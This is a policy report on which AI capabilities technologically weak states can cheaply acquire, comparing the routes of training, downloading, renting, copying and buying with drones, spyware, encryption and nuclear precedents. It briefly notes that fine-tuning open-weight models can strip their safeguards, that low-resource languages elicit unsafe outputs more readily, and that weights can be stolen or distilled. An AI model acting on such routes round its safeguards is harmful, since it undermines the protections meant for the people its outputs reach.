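# Which AI Capabilities Are Cheap for States With Weak Technological Bases to Acquire

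## What counts as a cheap AI capability, and for which states?

A country's ministries, armed forces and companies can acquire artificial intelligence (AI) by paying their own engineers to build a system, downloading one that a foreign company has published, subscribing to one that runs abroad, or importing a product with AI already inside it. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, its spread concerns arms-control specialists as well as development economists. Both groups need to know how much a state can obtain if it has no chip factories, few engineers and few large data centres.

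In *Democratizing Harm*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2021) called AI technologies "easier to acquire" than nuclear weapons and described them as spreading quickly to "less advanced states". A nuclear programme requires large amounts of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, and the powerful states that hold the technology have strong reasons to keep it from others. She argued that AI requires less capital than missiles or military bases and no comparably specialised science. Companies and universities do most of the development, largely for civilian ends, and release some of the algorithms as open source, so many kinds of actor can obtain and adapt them.

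Her subject was non-state groups, and she mentions weak states mostly in passing. Much of her battlefield evidence is also about cheap drones more than AI. The quadcopters that the Islamic State flew over Mosul, some 300 missions in one month, were small commercial machines that cost about $650 each. She also wrote a year before ChatGPT, and her argument rested on both low capital needs and easy copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so her point about capital no longer holds up well for a state that wants to build at the frontier. Copying has become easier than she described, because companies now publish finished models, which spare users the expensive work of applying an open-source algorithm themselves.

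### Four shortages

A technologically weak state has little advanced manufacturing, little large-scale computing of its own and, usually, few AI engineers. It may still be rich or well armed. The term covers four kinds of shortage, and a state may have some much more severely than others.

A state is short of industry when it cannot make chips, sensors or airframes and has to import them and their spare parts. It is short of compute, the computing power that AI needs, when it has few AI chips and few data centres with the electricity and cooling to run them. It is short of skilled people when too few of its citizens can install a system, adapt it and notice when it fails. It is short of organisation when its ministries, hospitals or army units cannot change their routines to make use of a new tool. Scholars of military technology use a related term, adoption capacity, for a state's ability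 to pay for a weapon and reorganise its forces around it.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) has a comparable list for development policy, the "four Cs" of connectivity, compute, context (meaning data) and competency. It does not list organisation separately, though organisation matters a great deal when the user is an army or a police force. Data is better treated as a cost of each task, because a state with plenty of medical images may have no recordings of its minority languages.

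Compute alone would be a poor test of a weak technological base because it would put France and Malawi in the same group. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

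Money is also a poor test, because it helps only where somebody is willing to sell, and some of what a state needs is slow to build at any price. The United Nations panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it. Kreps writes that in 2019 Iran sent swarms of drones against Saudi oil installations, and that they flew under the radar of missile defences directed at higher-flying aircraft. Saudi Arabia was much richer than Iran, so the episode suggests that a state's budget is an unreliable guide to its capabilities, though it is weak evidence about AI.

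Different types of state face different obstacles to acquiring AI capabilities. A poor state is short of nearly everything, and the World Bank describes AI adoption in low-income economies as very limited. A rich importer with little industry can pay for chips, finished systems and foreign engineers, but the engineers can leave, the sellers can stop selling, and its own agencies may never learn to run what they bought.

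A sanctioned state can have good engineers but lack willing sellers. North Korea, for example, built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks, and it has people who can solve hard technical problems and a government that can set them to work. For such a state, a free download may be easier to get than a cheap subscription because nobody has to accept its payment.

### Models, weights and compute

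Most current AI systems rely on a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Training uses those examples to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The most computationally intensive stage of training one takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

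Inference is running a trained model, as when someone types a question and the model produces an answer. Running one copy takes far less compute than training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) guessed that a single copy needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". A service with many thousands of users needs thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or language. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

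The developer of a closed model does not release the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud. This is called hosted access. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider can monitor, limit or cut off its use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can adapt such a model but usually cannot rebuild it from scratch, because the training data and much of the method stay private. Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available models in data to April 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, on the OECD's AI site, although this count does not measure the models' quality.

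A developer who releases a model's weights cannot take them back, as NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, has pointed out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point and adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model.

That finality limits the comparison with nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment because both require large investments and a physical input (chips or uranium) that few can make and an outside authority could track. The nuclear record is encouraging for advocates of controls, because states that learned how a bomb works often still failed to build one for lack of means. But Sastry and colleagues found no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Published weights let a person with moderate machine-learning skill skip training and the huge amount of compute it requires.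 In terms of their analogy, it is as if enriched uranium could be copied over the internet. The recipient still needs chips to run the model, but that requirement is much easier to meet.

### Five routes

A state can train a model itself, but very few countries do so at the frontier. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in all other countries combined produced 13. More states could train specialised systems, some of which perform impressively in their own field with far less compute than a frontier model needs.

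A state with a weak technological base can download an open-weight model, usually for free, but it has to run the model on chips it owns or rents.

It can rent, that is, pay for hosted access to a model that stays with its developer. This is the route with the widest reach so far. In mid-2025 more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam in the lead, according to the World Bank. Most of that is presumably people at their phones and desks, and it is weak evidence about what their governments can do. (Renting chips from a cloud company is something else. A state might do that in order to run a model it had downloaded.)

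A state can copy a closed model without the owner's consent. The crude way is to steal the weights, and the other is distillation, in which engineers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" so that the student gains some of the teacher's ability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation also has legitimate uses. It needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself exceed the state of the art.

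A state can also buy a finished system, such as a city camera network that recognises faces or a drone that follows a target. The seller has already chosen the model, fitted it to the hardware and tested it, so the buyer may never handle the model itself.

### The cost account

A capability is something an organisation can do, such as reading licence plates at a border or finding flaws in its own software. A model is only one part of it. The United Nations panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means working AI into how an organisation operates and makes decisions. According to the panel, access alone creates no economic value. Kreps's claim is mainly about access. Judging whether a capability is cheap requires counting the costs of both access and adoption, and six items make up most of the total.

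The first cost is the purchase price, which gets the most attention. It can be zero for a download, a fee per use for hosted access, or a large contract for a finished system. The second is the compute to run the model, which recurs for as long as anyone uses it. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that running models, known as inference, makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Chip prices and restrictions on who may buy chips are a separate subject.

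The third item is people, both engineers to install and adapt the model and staff who know the task well enough to catch its mistakes. The fourth is data. AI development covers a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The panel estimates that over 1,000 now have the social and digital foundations to be included, if someone pays for the work. The gap also affects safety, because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English.

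The fifth item, integration into an organisation, is the hardest to price. The obstacles the panel lists include high upfront costs, uncertain returns, difficulty finding a use that works, and resistance to change. As a result, the benefits go "where institutions, skills and data already exist", as Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said in the United Nations (2026) announcement of the panel's report.

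The last item is dependence on a supplier who can withdraw. The state is not billed for this directly. The cost is what it would lose if the supplier stopped, or what it spends on a fallback. Sastry and colleagues list espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference as dangers for a country that relies on data centres abroad or under foreign control. An open-weight model removes part of this risk, because the producer cannot revoke it and sensitive data can stay in the country.

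How a state acquires a capability changes what it has to pay for. If it uses a model hosted by a provider, it doesn't need its own chips or most of the engineers, but it depends wholly on the provider. If it downloads a model instead, it needs the chips and more engineers but is largely independent of the provider.

| Route | Purchase price | Compute to run it | People needed | What a supplier can withdraw |
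|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Very high at the frontier, lower for a narrow model | Own or rented chips | Researchers and engineers | New chips, rented chips |
| Download | Usually none | Own or rented chips | Engineers to install and adapt | Rented chips, future versions |
| Rent | Fee for use | The provider's, within the fee | Few | The entire service |
| Copy | No licence, but the cost of theft or distillation | Own or rented chips | Hackers or machine-learning engineers | Access to the teacher model |
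| Buy a finished system | Contract price | Often within the contract | Operators | Updates, spare parts, support |

The table has no column for data or integration because these depend more on the task than on the route. An army that wants its units to act on what a model detects in drone footage has to retrain those units whether it downloads or rents the model.

A capability is cheap for a particular state when that state can cover all six items with what it has or can readily get. A single total in dollars would mislead, since a surplus on one item does not always make up for a gap in another. A lower licence fee does not help a ministry that has nobody who can keep a server running. The same camera network can be a routine purchase for a rich importer, unaffordable for a poor state and unobtainable for a sanctioned one.

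AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for retinal damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness if untreated. The United Nations panel credits the AI, together with an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment, with saving thousands from preventable blindness. Even if the model had been free, the organisers would still have needed cameras that photograph the retina, staff who could take usable pictures, a check of the model's accuracy on local patients, a way to explain the result in the patient's own language, and a clinic within reach with a doctor in it. Without the clinics, a health ministry could use the same model to identify patients but could not treat them. The model is probably the smallest expense, though this is a judgement based on what the work requires, not on the programme's accounts.

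## What did earlier dual-use technologies show about who can adopt them?

Long before today's AI models, political scientists were asking why a state can acquire a technology and still fail to use it. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania gave the best-known answer, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that a state needs both money and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations. His critics think most states face higher barriers, because advanced weapons depend on factories, infrastructure and skills they do not have. The spread of armed drones, commercial spyware, encryption software and nuclear technology offers a test of both views.

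### Money and organisation

Horowitz's first variable is financial intensity, which covers the cost of each unit of hardware and whether the underlying technology has a civilian market. Civilian sales help because they pay for development and bring in competing suppliers. His other variable is organisational capital, an armed force's ability to absorb disruption. Forces that are young, spend heavily on research and define their mission broadly should have more of it.

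Horowitz expects expensive innovations that fit existing routines, such as nuclear weapons, to spread mainly to rich states, while poorer states look for substitutes such as alliances. Cheap innovations that disrupt routines, such as suicide bombing by militant groups, should favour small, new organisations over large, established ones. Few navies have managed carrier warfare because it requires both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. Innovations that are cheap and require little change should spread fast and leave their inventors with only a short lead.

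The aircraft carrier also shows how an inventor can fall behind. Britain's navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and used carrier planes mostly as spotters for those ships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a moving airfield, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to do the same and failed.

Organisational capital is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used a militant group's age as a sign of how flexible it was. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, objected in an exchange on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why an army failed than for predicting which one will fail.

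In 2018 Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that go into many products, and described two ways military use of AI might spread.

In one scenario, armed forces and companies use much the same AI. Firms spread it for profit, researchers publish their methods, and nobody keeps a lead for long. Image recognition fits this scenario because sorting holiday photographs and searching drone footage involve the same basic task. In the other scenario, the most valuable military systems have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would have to steal such a system or work out its principles by watching it, so the first state to adopt it could stay ahead for years. He added that even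 image recognition might need protection against hacking and deception before soldiers could use it in the field.

Neither scenario covers technologically weak states in much detail. In the first, Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow quickly. He expected the second to concentrate competition among the United States, China and Russia. His remarks on hardware are more relevant. If training stayed too expensive for most countries, he expected AI to reach them only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. He knew that Google had opened its TensorFlow software to the public in 2015, but that gave users tools for building a model, not a trained one. Today's open-weight models come already trained and are a faster channel than any he listed.

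### The case for slower spread

*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (Gilli and Gilli 2016) makes the fullest argument that advanced weapons stay out of most states' reach. It argues that making them requires laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them requires organisation and infrastructure. The paper tests this argument on surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. It finds that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt these systems.

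*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), an excerpt published in The Diplomat, reported that one high-end drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper needs 300 to 600 highly skilled people on the ground. The United States had more experience with drones than any other country, yet it still blamed human error for 40% of its drone crashes. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, flew 3% of the surveillance missions and helped to track and destroy 40% of Iraq's tanks. It relied on satellites to relay its images, command centres to process them and fighter jets to attack the targets. A military satellite communications programme alone costs billions of dollars. The excerpt concluded that the use of drone strikes "will not proliferate".

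Their second article, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), is about copying weapons. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, even with globalised supply chains and cyber-espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to growing complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a copyist with most of the plans still needs years of testing and correction. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they noted that an engine with a 0.1% chance of failure is not good enough for a single-engine jet.

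A critic in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) pointed out that the China study does not discuss the arms trade at length. That omission matters a great deal for weak states, which usually try to buy fighters rather than copy them. The critic also observed that governments sign non-proliferation treaties because technical difficulty alone does not hold back enough states. Stealth is an extreme case, which Horowitz called uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years. The China study is good evidence about the hardest technologies to copy, but it offers little evidence about what an ordinary army can do with an ordinary product.

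Sociologists of science also attribute failed copying to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American bomb designers and the histories of several national programmes. They argued that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on this knowledge that if one generation of designers retired without training another, a later one would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

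One of their main pieces of evidence is how long it took other countries to copy the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet team needed about four years after the war to test its own version. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. These delays are only suggestive evidence, since both countries also had to produce plutonium, and shortages would have delayed them whatever their designers knew.

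An American experiment suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to designing a bomb. From 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory paid three young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information. After about two and a half years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to machine the parts, obtain the plutonium or test the result, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is needed at those stages.

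### Armed drones

Missile-armed drones are the best test of the two theories, because Gilli and Gilli made a clear prediction about them and we can check it against the next ten years of sales. The main category is the medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone, which can circle for many hours while people on the ground fly it. Software that lets a drone guide itself came later and is bought separately.

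In 2016 almost a dozen states had armed drones, according to Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, lists 54 countries in *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), including Togo, Djibouti, Burkina Faso and the Maldives. The two counts may not use the same criteria, and some of the 54 are doubtful. Turkmenistan, for example, may have bought its drones for parades. Even after a generous deduction for such cases, the number has roughly quadrupled, and many of the new countries are poor.

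Most new buyers of armed drones bought them from Turkey. Drone Wars UK counts twenty-four countries that have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, covers 633 transfers of military drones of all kinds between 1995 and September 2023. Of the 84 transfers to Africa, 51 took place after the beginning of 2020. Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones from 2018 onwards, of which Turkey made 65%, China 26% and the United States 8%.

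Price explains part of this. A Bayraktar TB2, the most popular Turkish model, costs around $5 million and a Reaper an estimated $20 million, according to International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024). China and Iran sell even cheaper drones, which analysts consider less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude. But buyers pay for more than the aircraft. Croatia ordered six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training for around $95 million, or nearly $16 million each. Angola signed a deal for Turkish drones in 2023 and was still waiting for them in 2024, reportedly because of its financial difficulties.

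Gilli and Gilli were wrong because they had in mind the American way of using drones, with pilots on one continent and targets on another. In Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016), an expert distinguished that global reach from a lower tier of states with Chinese drones that fly only a few hundred miles from their controllers. A government fighting rebels on its own territory can manage with the shorter range, and without most of the satellites, foreign bases and data links that made the American system so expensive.

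Suppliers also provided much of the organisation that buyers lacked. Qatari pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer, Baykar, promised two more years of support. Industry representatives and analysts told Crisis Group that Turkish firms send staff to importing countries for a year or more. Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew Azerbaijan's TB2s in the 2020 war with Armenia, because Azerbaijan used them so soon after ordering them. It also thinks contractors probably operate the drones at a base in eastern Libya. Turkey told United Nations investigators that the drones in question in Somalia belonged to its own forces. In such cases, a state can get the effect of a weapon without adopting it in Horowitz's sense.

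Drone production has spread much more slowly than drone ownership, as Gilli and Gilli would expect. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing its own armed drone, cancelled it in 2022 and then took delivery of Turkish ones. India gave up on its design in January 2024 after more than a decade. Neither is an especially weak state. Turkey began offering large contracts to private firms in 2004, and its drone makers now rely on some 2,000 small and medium-sized companies for parts. Iran has also built and exported drones, despite being under sanctions for much of that time, but it has a large population of engineers and accepts lower quality.

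#### What the statistics show

In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled the first systematic dataset on which countries had drones and found that a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated types. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but threats alone did not explain the pattern.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Up to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to its chances of pursuing or obtaining them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The researchers attribute this to China's entry into the market, since it would sell to governments that Western suppliers turned away. According to *Drone Transfers Data*, from the think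 tank CSIS, China delivered 163 strike-capable drones from 2008 to 2018, and the leading customers for Chinese drones of all kinds were the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan. These data are observational, and other things changed for authoritarian governments around 2011, including the Arab uprisings. But a new seller is the most plausible reason the buyers changed so abruptly, since their technical abilities can hardly have improved that fast.

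#### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary 1987 agreement among governments that export missiles and related equipment, was supposed to slow this trade. Members promise to be very reluctant to sell any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States applied the rule to large drones and so turned down many customers. In July 2020 it began to interpret the rule more loosely, but it has still exported few armed drones. CNAS concludes that American restraint led to Chinese and Turkish competition and reduced American influence over who acquired which drones.

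China has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, so its drone sales fit the usual pattern of an outside supplier undercutting a cartel. Turkey, the larger seller, has been a member since 1997. Its TB2 drone carries only about 150 kilograms, well below the regime's threshold, which was set with missiles in mind. A small drone with small guided bombs was still enough for most buyers.

Crisis Group judges that each new round of sanctions on Turkey seems to have invigorated domestic production. Canada stopped supplying cameras and targeting sensors for Turkey's TB2 drone in 2020 because of the drone's role in Azerbaijan's war, and the Turkish company Aselsan has been helping to equip it with optics instead. Crisis Group's judgment is plausible for a country with Turkey's industry, but a state with no optics company would have had no domestic replacement.

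#### What the buyers achieved

Drones helped Azerbaijan recapture much of the territory it had lost to Armenian control in the 1990s. Ukraine used TB2 drones against Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but observers have seen little of them since that August. By then, at least eight had crashed or been shot down. This fits the 2016 judgement of Horowitz and colleagues that air defences would keep drones from deciding wars between states.

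The evidence on using armed drones against insurgents is mixed. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive*, compared eighteen countries with armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and found that drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. Their cases include the United States, Britain and Israel, so the average result may not hold for an army with little experience and few analysts. The analysis also ends before most African governments received their Turkish drones.

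Many of those governments have killed civilians in drone strikes. At least 943 civilians died in 50 or more strikes across six African countries between November 2021 and November 2024, according to Drone Wars UK's *Death on Delivery*. Nigeria's armed forces killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in December 2023. Some of these deaths reflect how governments choose to fight, but poor intelligence also contributes. *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, describes how overconfidence in drones diverts money from building reliable intelligence services.

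Other buyers have struggled to maintain or operate their drones. Iraq received at least four Chinese CH-4s in 2015, but an American military report suggested that only one still worked by 2019. Jordan was unhappy with its six and put them up for sale. Niger received six TB2s before it had finished building a base for them or training people to interpret their images. Buyers also rely on the supplier for ammunition, spare parts and software upgrades, and only Turkish companies make the guided micro-rockets that fit some of the drones.

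The two theories explain different stages of drone adoption. Horowitz's variables explain reasonably well how fast ownership spread once the price fell and sellers supplied the training. Gilli and Gilli were right about production, and right that fewer states can use drones skillfully than own them, but they were wrong to infer that states without the full infrastructure would not carry out strikes.

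### Commercial spyware

Spyware is software that an agency plants on a phone to read its messages and listen through its microphone. It usually gets in without the owner noticing by exploiting flaws that the phone's manufacturer doesn't know about. Finding these flaws takes rare skills, so very few states could do it unaided. A small group of companies, the best known being Israel's NSO Group, finds the flaws and sells spyware to states as a service.

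In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment found public evidence that at least 74 governments had contracted for spyware or digital forensics tools since 2011. Of these, 44 were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. The total overstates how many bought spyware, since forensics tools often only unlock phones the police already hold, but it also leaves out purchases that stayed secret.

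The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto used a more direct method in *Hide and Seek* (2018). Its researchers scanned the internet for servers running Pegasus, NSO's main product, sorted them into 36 systems and looked for traces of infected phones. They found suspected infections in 45 countries. An infection in a country does not prove that its government was the customer, since some operators spied abroad.

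The cost of commercial spyware was modest for a state. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhone users, plus a $500,000 installation fee. Ethiopia, then one of the poorest countries in the world, paid NSO's Italian competitor Hacking Team about $1 million. It got into phones with the product but could not keep the operation secret. Documents leaked from Hacking Team in 2015 show its staff complaining that the Ethiopians' clumsy use of the product had allowed the Citizen Lab to detect it.

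Adopting spyware required little organisational change, because security services already followed people and listened to their calls, and spyware gave them a better way to do it. This agrees with Horowitz's theory, and spyware may be the closest precedent for a weak state renting a capable AI model.

Spyware suppliers and their governments kept more control over their products than drone makers did. Israel licenses each export, and in late 2021 it reportedly cut the list of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. In November 2021, the United States put the Israeli spyware company NSO on a trade blacklist. Other vendors met some of the demand, so a determined buyer could often find a replacement. But Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware relies on, so it soon stops working for a customer that loses its supplier.

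### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the cold war, mostly governments used it, and the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. That rule was workable while encryption required special equipment, but it became much harder to enforce once an ordinary personal computer could encrypt messages in software.

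In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave private users strong encryption. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules restricted software but not books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

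As a compromise, the US government allowed exports of encryption with short keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a fast computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and in 1997 a student at Berkeley did it in three and a half hours with around 250. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Cheap computing had made strong encryption available to everybody, and it had also made short keys insecure.

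Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export controls on consumer encryption products. The controls had some effect, because for several years many people abroad used American browsers with deliberately weak security.

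Having encryption software did not mean being able to use it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP. Only four succeeded, and three sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. The sample was tiny, and a ministry with a few trained staff would presumably have done better than these ordinary computer users. Later products removed most of the difficulty by encrypting messages automatically, and phone users now rely on strong encryption without knowing it is there.

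### Nuclear technology and the Khan network

Nuclear technology is subject to the most careful export controls, and Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spent about fifteen years getting round them. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium company, and he took the company's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast so that the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, gather near the middle. Each machine separates only a little, so a bomb programme needs thousands of them linked together.

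From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold designs, parts and complete centrifuges to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the network ordered from workshops and trading companies in Malaysia, Dubai, Turkey and elsewhere, often for parts that looked harmless individually. So the three countries could buy goods that no government in the official export-control system would have sold them, though they used the goods very differently.

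Libya had oil money and few engineers. In 1997 it obtained 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. It ordered 10,000 of a better type and later received drawings of a nuclear weapon. By 2002 it had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges, and it never produced enriched uranium. Libyan officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that they had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon drawings. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted, and in December the government gave up the programme.

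Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and components in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. It had to learn how to make and balance the centrifuges itself, and it later developed better ones. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 using plutonium from its own reactor. In 2010, it showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges.

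Three customers are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and they differed in more than engineering skill. Libya's leaders, for example, also wanted to escape sanctions. But the order of results matches the order of technical skill, not wealth, as one would expect from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. It also suggests that Horowitz's two variables leave something out. Libya had the money, and a small secret programme hardly required it to reorganise its army, but it lacked people who could make unfamiliar machinery work.

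### Buying, building and copying

In all these cases, states that bought a working product got further, and sooner, than states that tried to make one, probably because a seller can build much of the required knowledge into the product and send people to supply the rest. Togo could fly Turkish aircraft without an aircraft industry like Turkey's, and Ethiopia could use spyware without anyone who could find flaws in a phone. Libya also bought, but what Khan sold it was closer to an unassembled factory than a working product. For any AI offer, it is therefore useful to ask how much work remains for the buyer after delivery.

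Controls failed when another supplier would provide an adequate substitute. That supplier could be outside the agreement, as China was with the MTCR and Pakistan with nuclear exports, or a member with a product just below the limit. Even a regime that covers every seller of the best technology may do little if the second best is good enough for the buyer's purpose, as it usually was for governments fighting lightly armed rebels.

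Ease of copying made the largest difference to who could adopt earlier dual-use technologies. Once encryption software was public, each new user cost nothing, and no official could recall a copy. Centrifuges and enriched uranium stayed scarce, and controlling them delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades in some places, though it did not stop Pakistan or North Korea. Physical scarcity gave governments time and a chance to intercept shipments, but this helped less when buyers were more capable of producing the equipment and material themselves.

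Spyware is an exception to this rule. Its code is easy to copy, but most governments that use it still depend on a vendor because a software update can make last year's phone exploit worthless. A 1990s copy of the encryption program PGP can still protect a message if the key is long enough. An open-weight model also keeps working, but how long it remains useful depends on the task. A model that translates documents will go on translating them. One used against an opponent with newer models may lose its value almost as fast as spyware, and the state will then need a supplier again.

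## Can a technologically weak state train its own frontier model?

A state that trained its own models could replace an outdated one without going back to a supplier. No technologically weak state has trained a frontier model, and the published costs are more than nearly all of them could afford. Matching the frontier models of two or three years ago costs much less, and that cost keeps falling.

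### What a frontier run costs

The largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, about as much as 100,000 chips can do in 100 days. At a rental price of around $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which over 100 days would average roughly 130 megawatts. xAI's public statements were often vague, so the true figures could be quite different.

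No public estimate of training cost exists for the leading closed models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute), but developers now disclose so little that larger runs may well have taken place. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion of its weights at a time, compared with about 50 billion in most open-weight models. This guess about the model's size does not give its training cost.

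Company budgets give a rough idea of the spending involved. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These sums presumably cover serving customers as well as training models.

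Some very good models have cost much less to train. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison 2025). But such figures normally cover only the final training run, which produces the released model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6% of it going on final training runs. Most of the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never released.

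Staff are the other large expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the development cost of the models it examined in detail. Hardware made up 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. These figures are for an older generation of models, but they suggest that cheap oil or hydropower gives a state little advantage, since free electricity would have saved at most 6%. According to Epoch AI, the study also projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same pace.

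### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who can train what. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *f_h(i)*, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, *p*:

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

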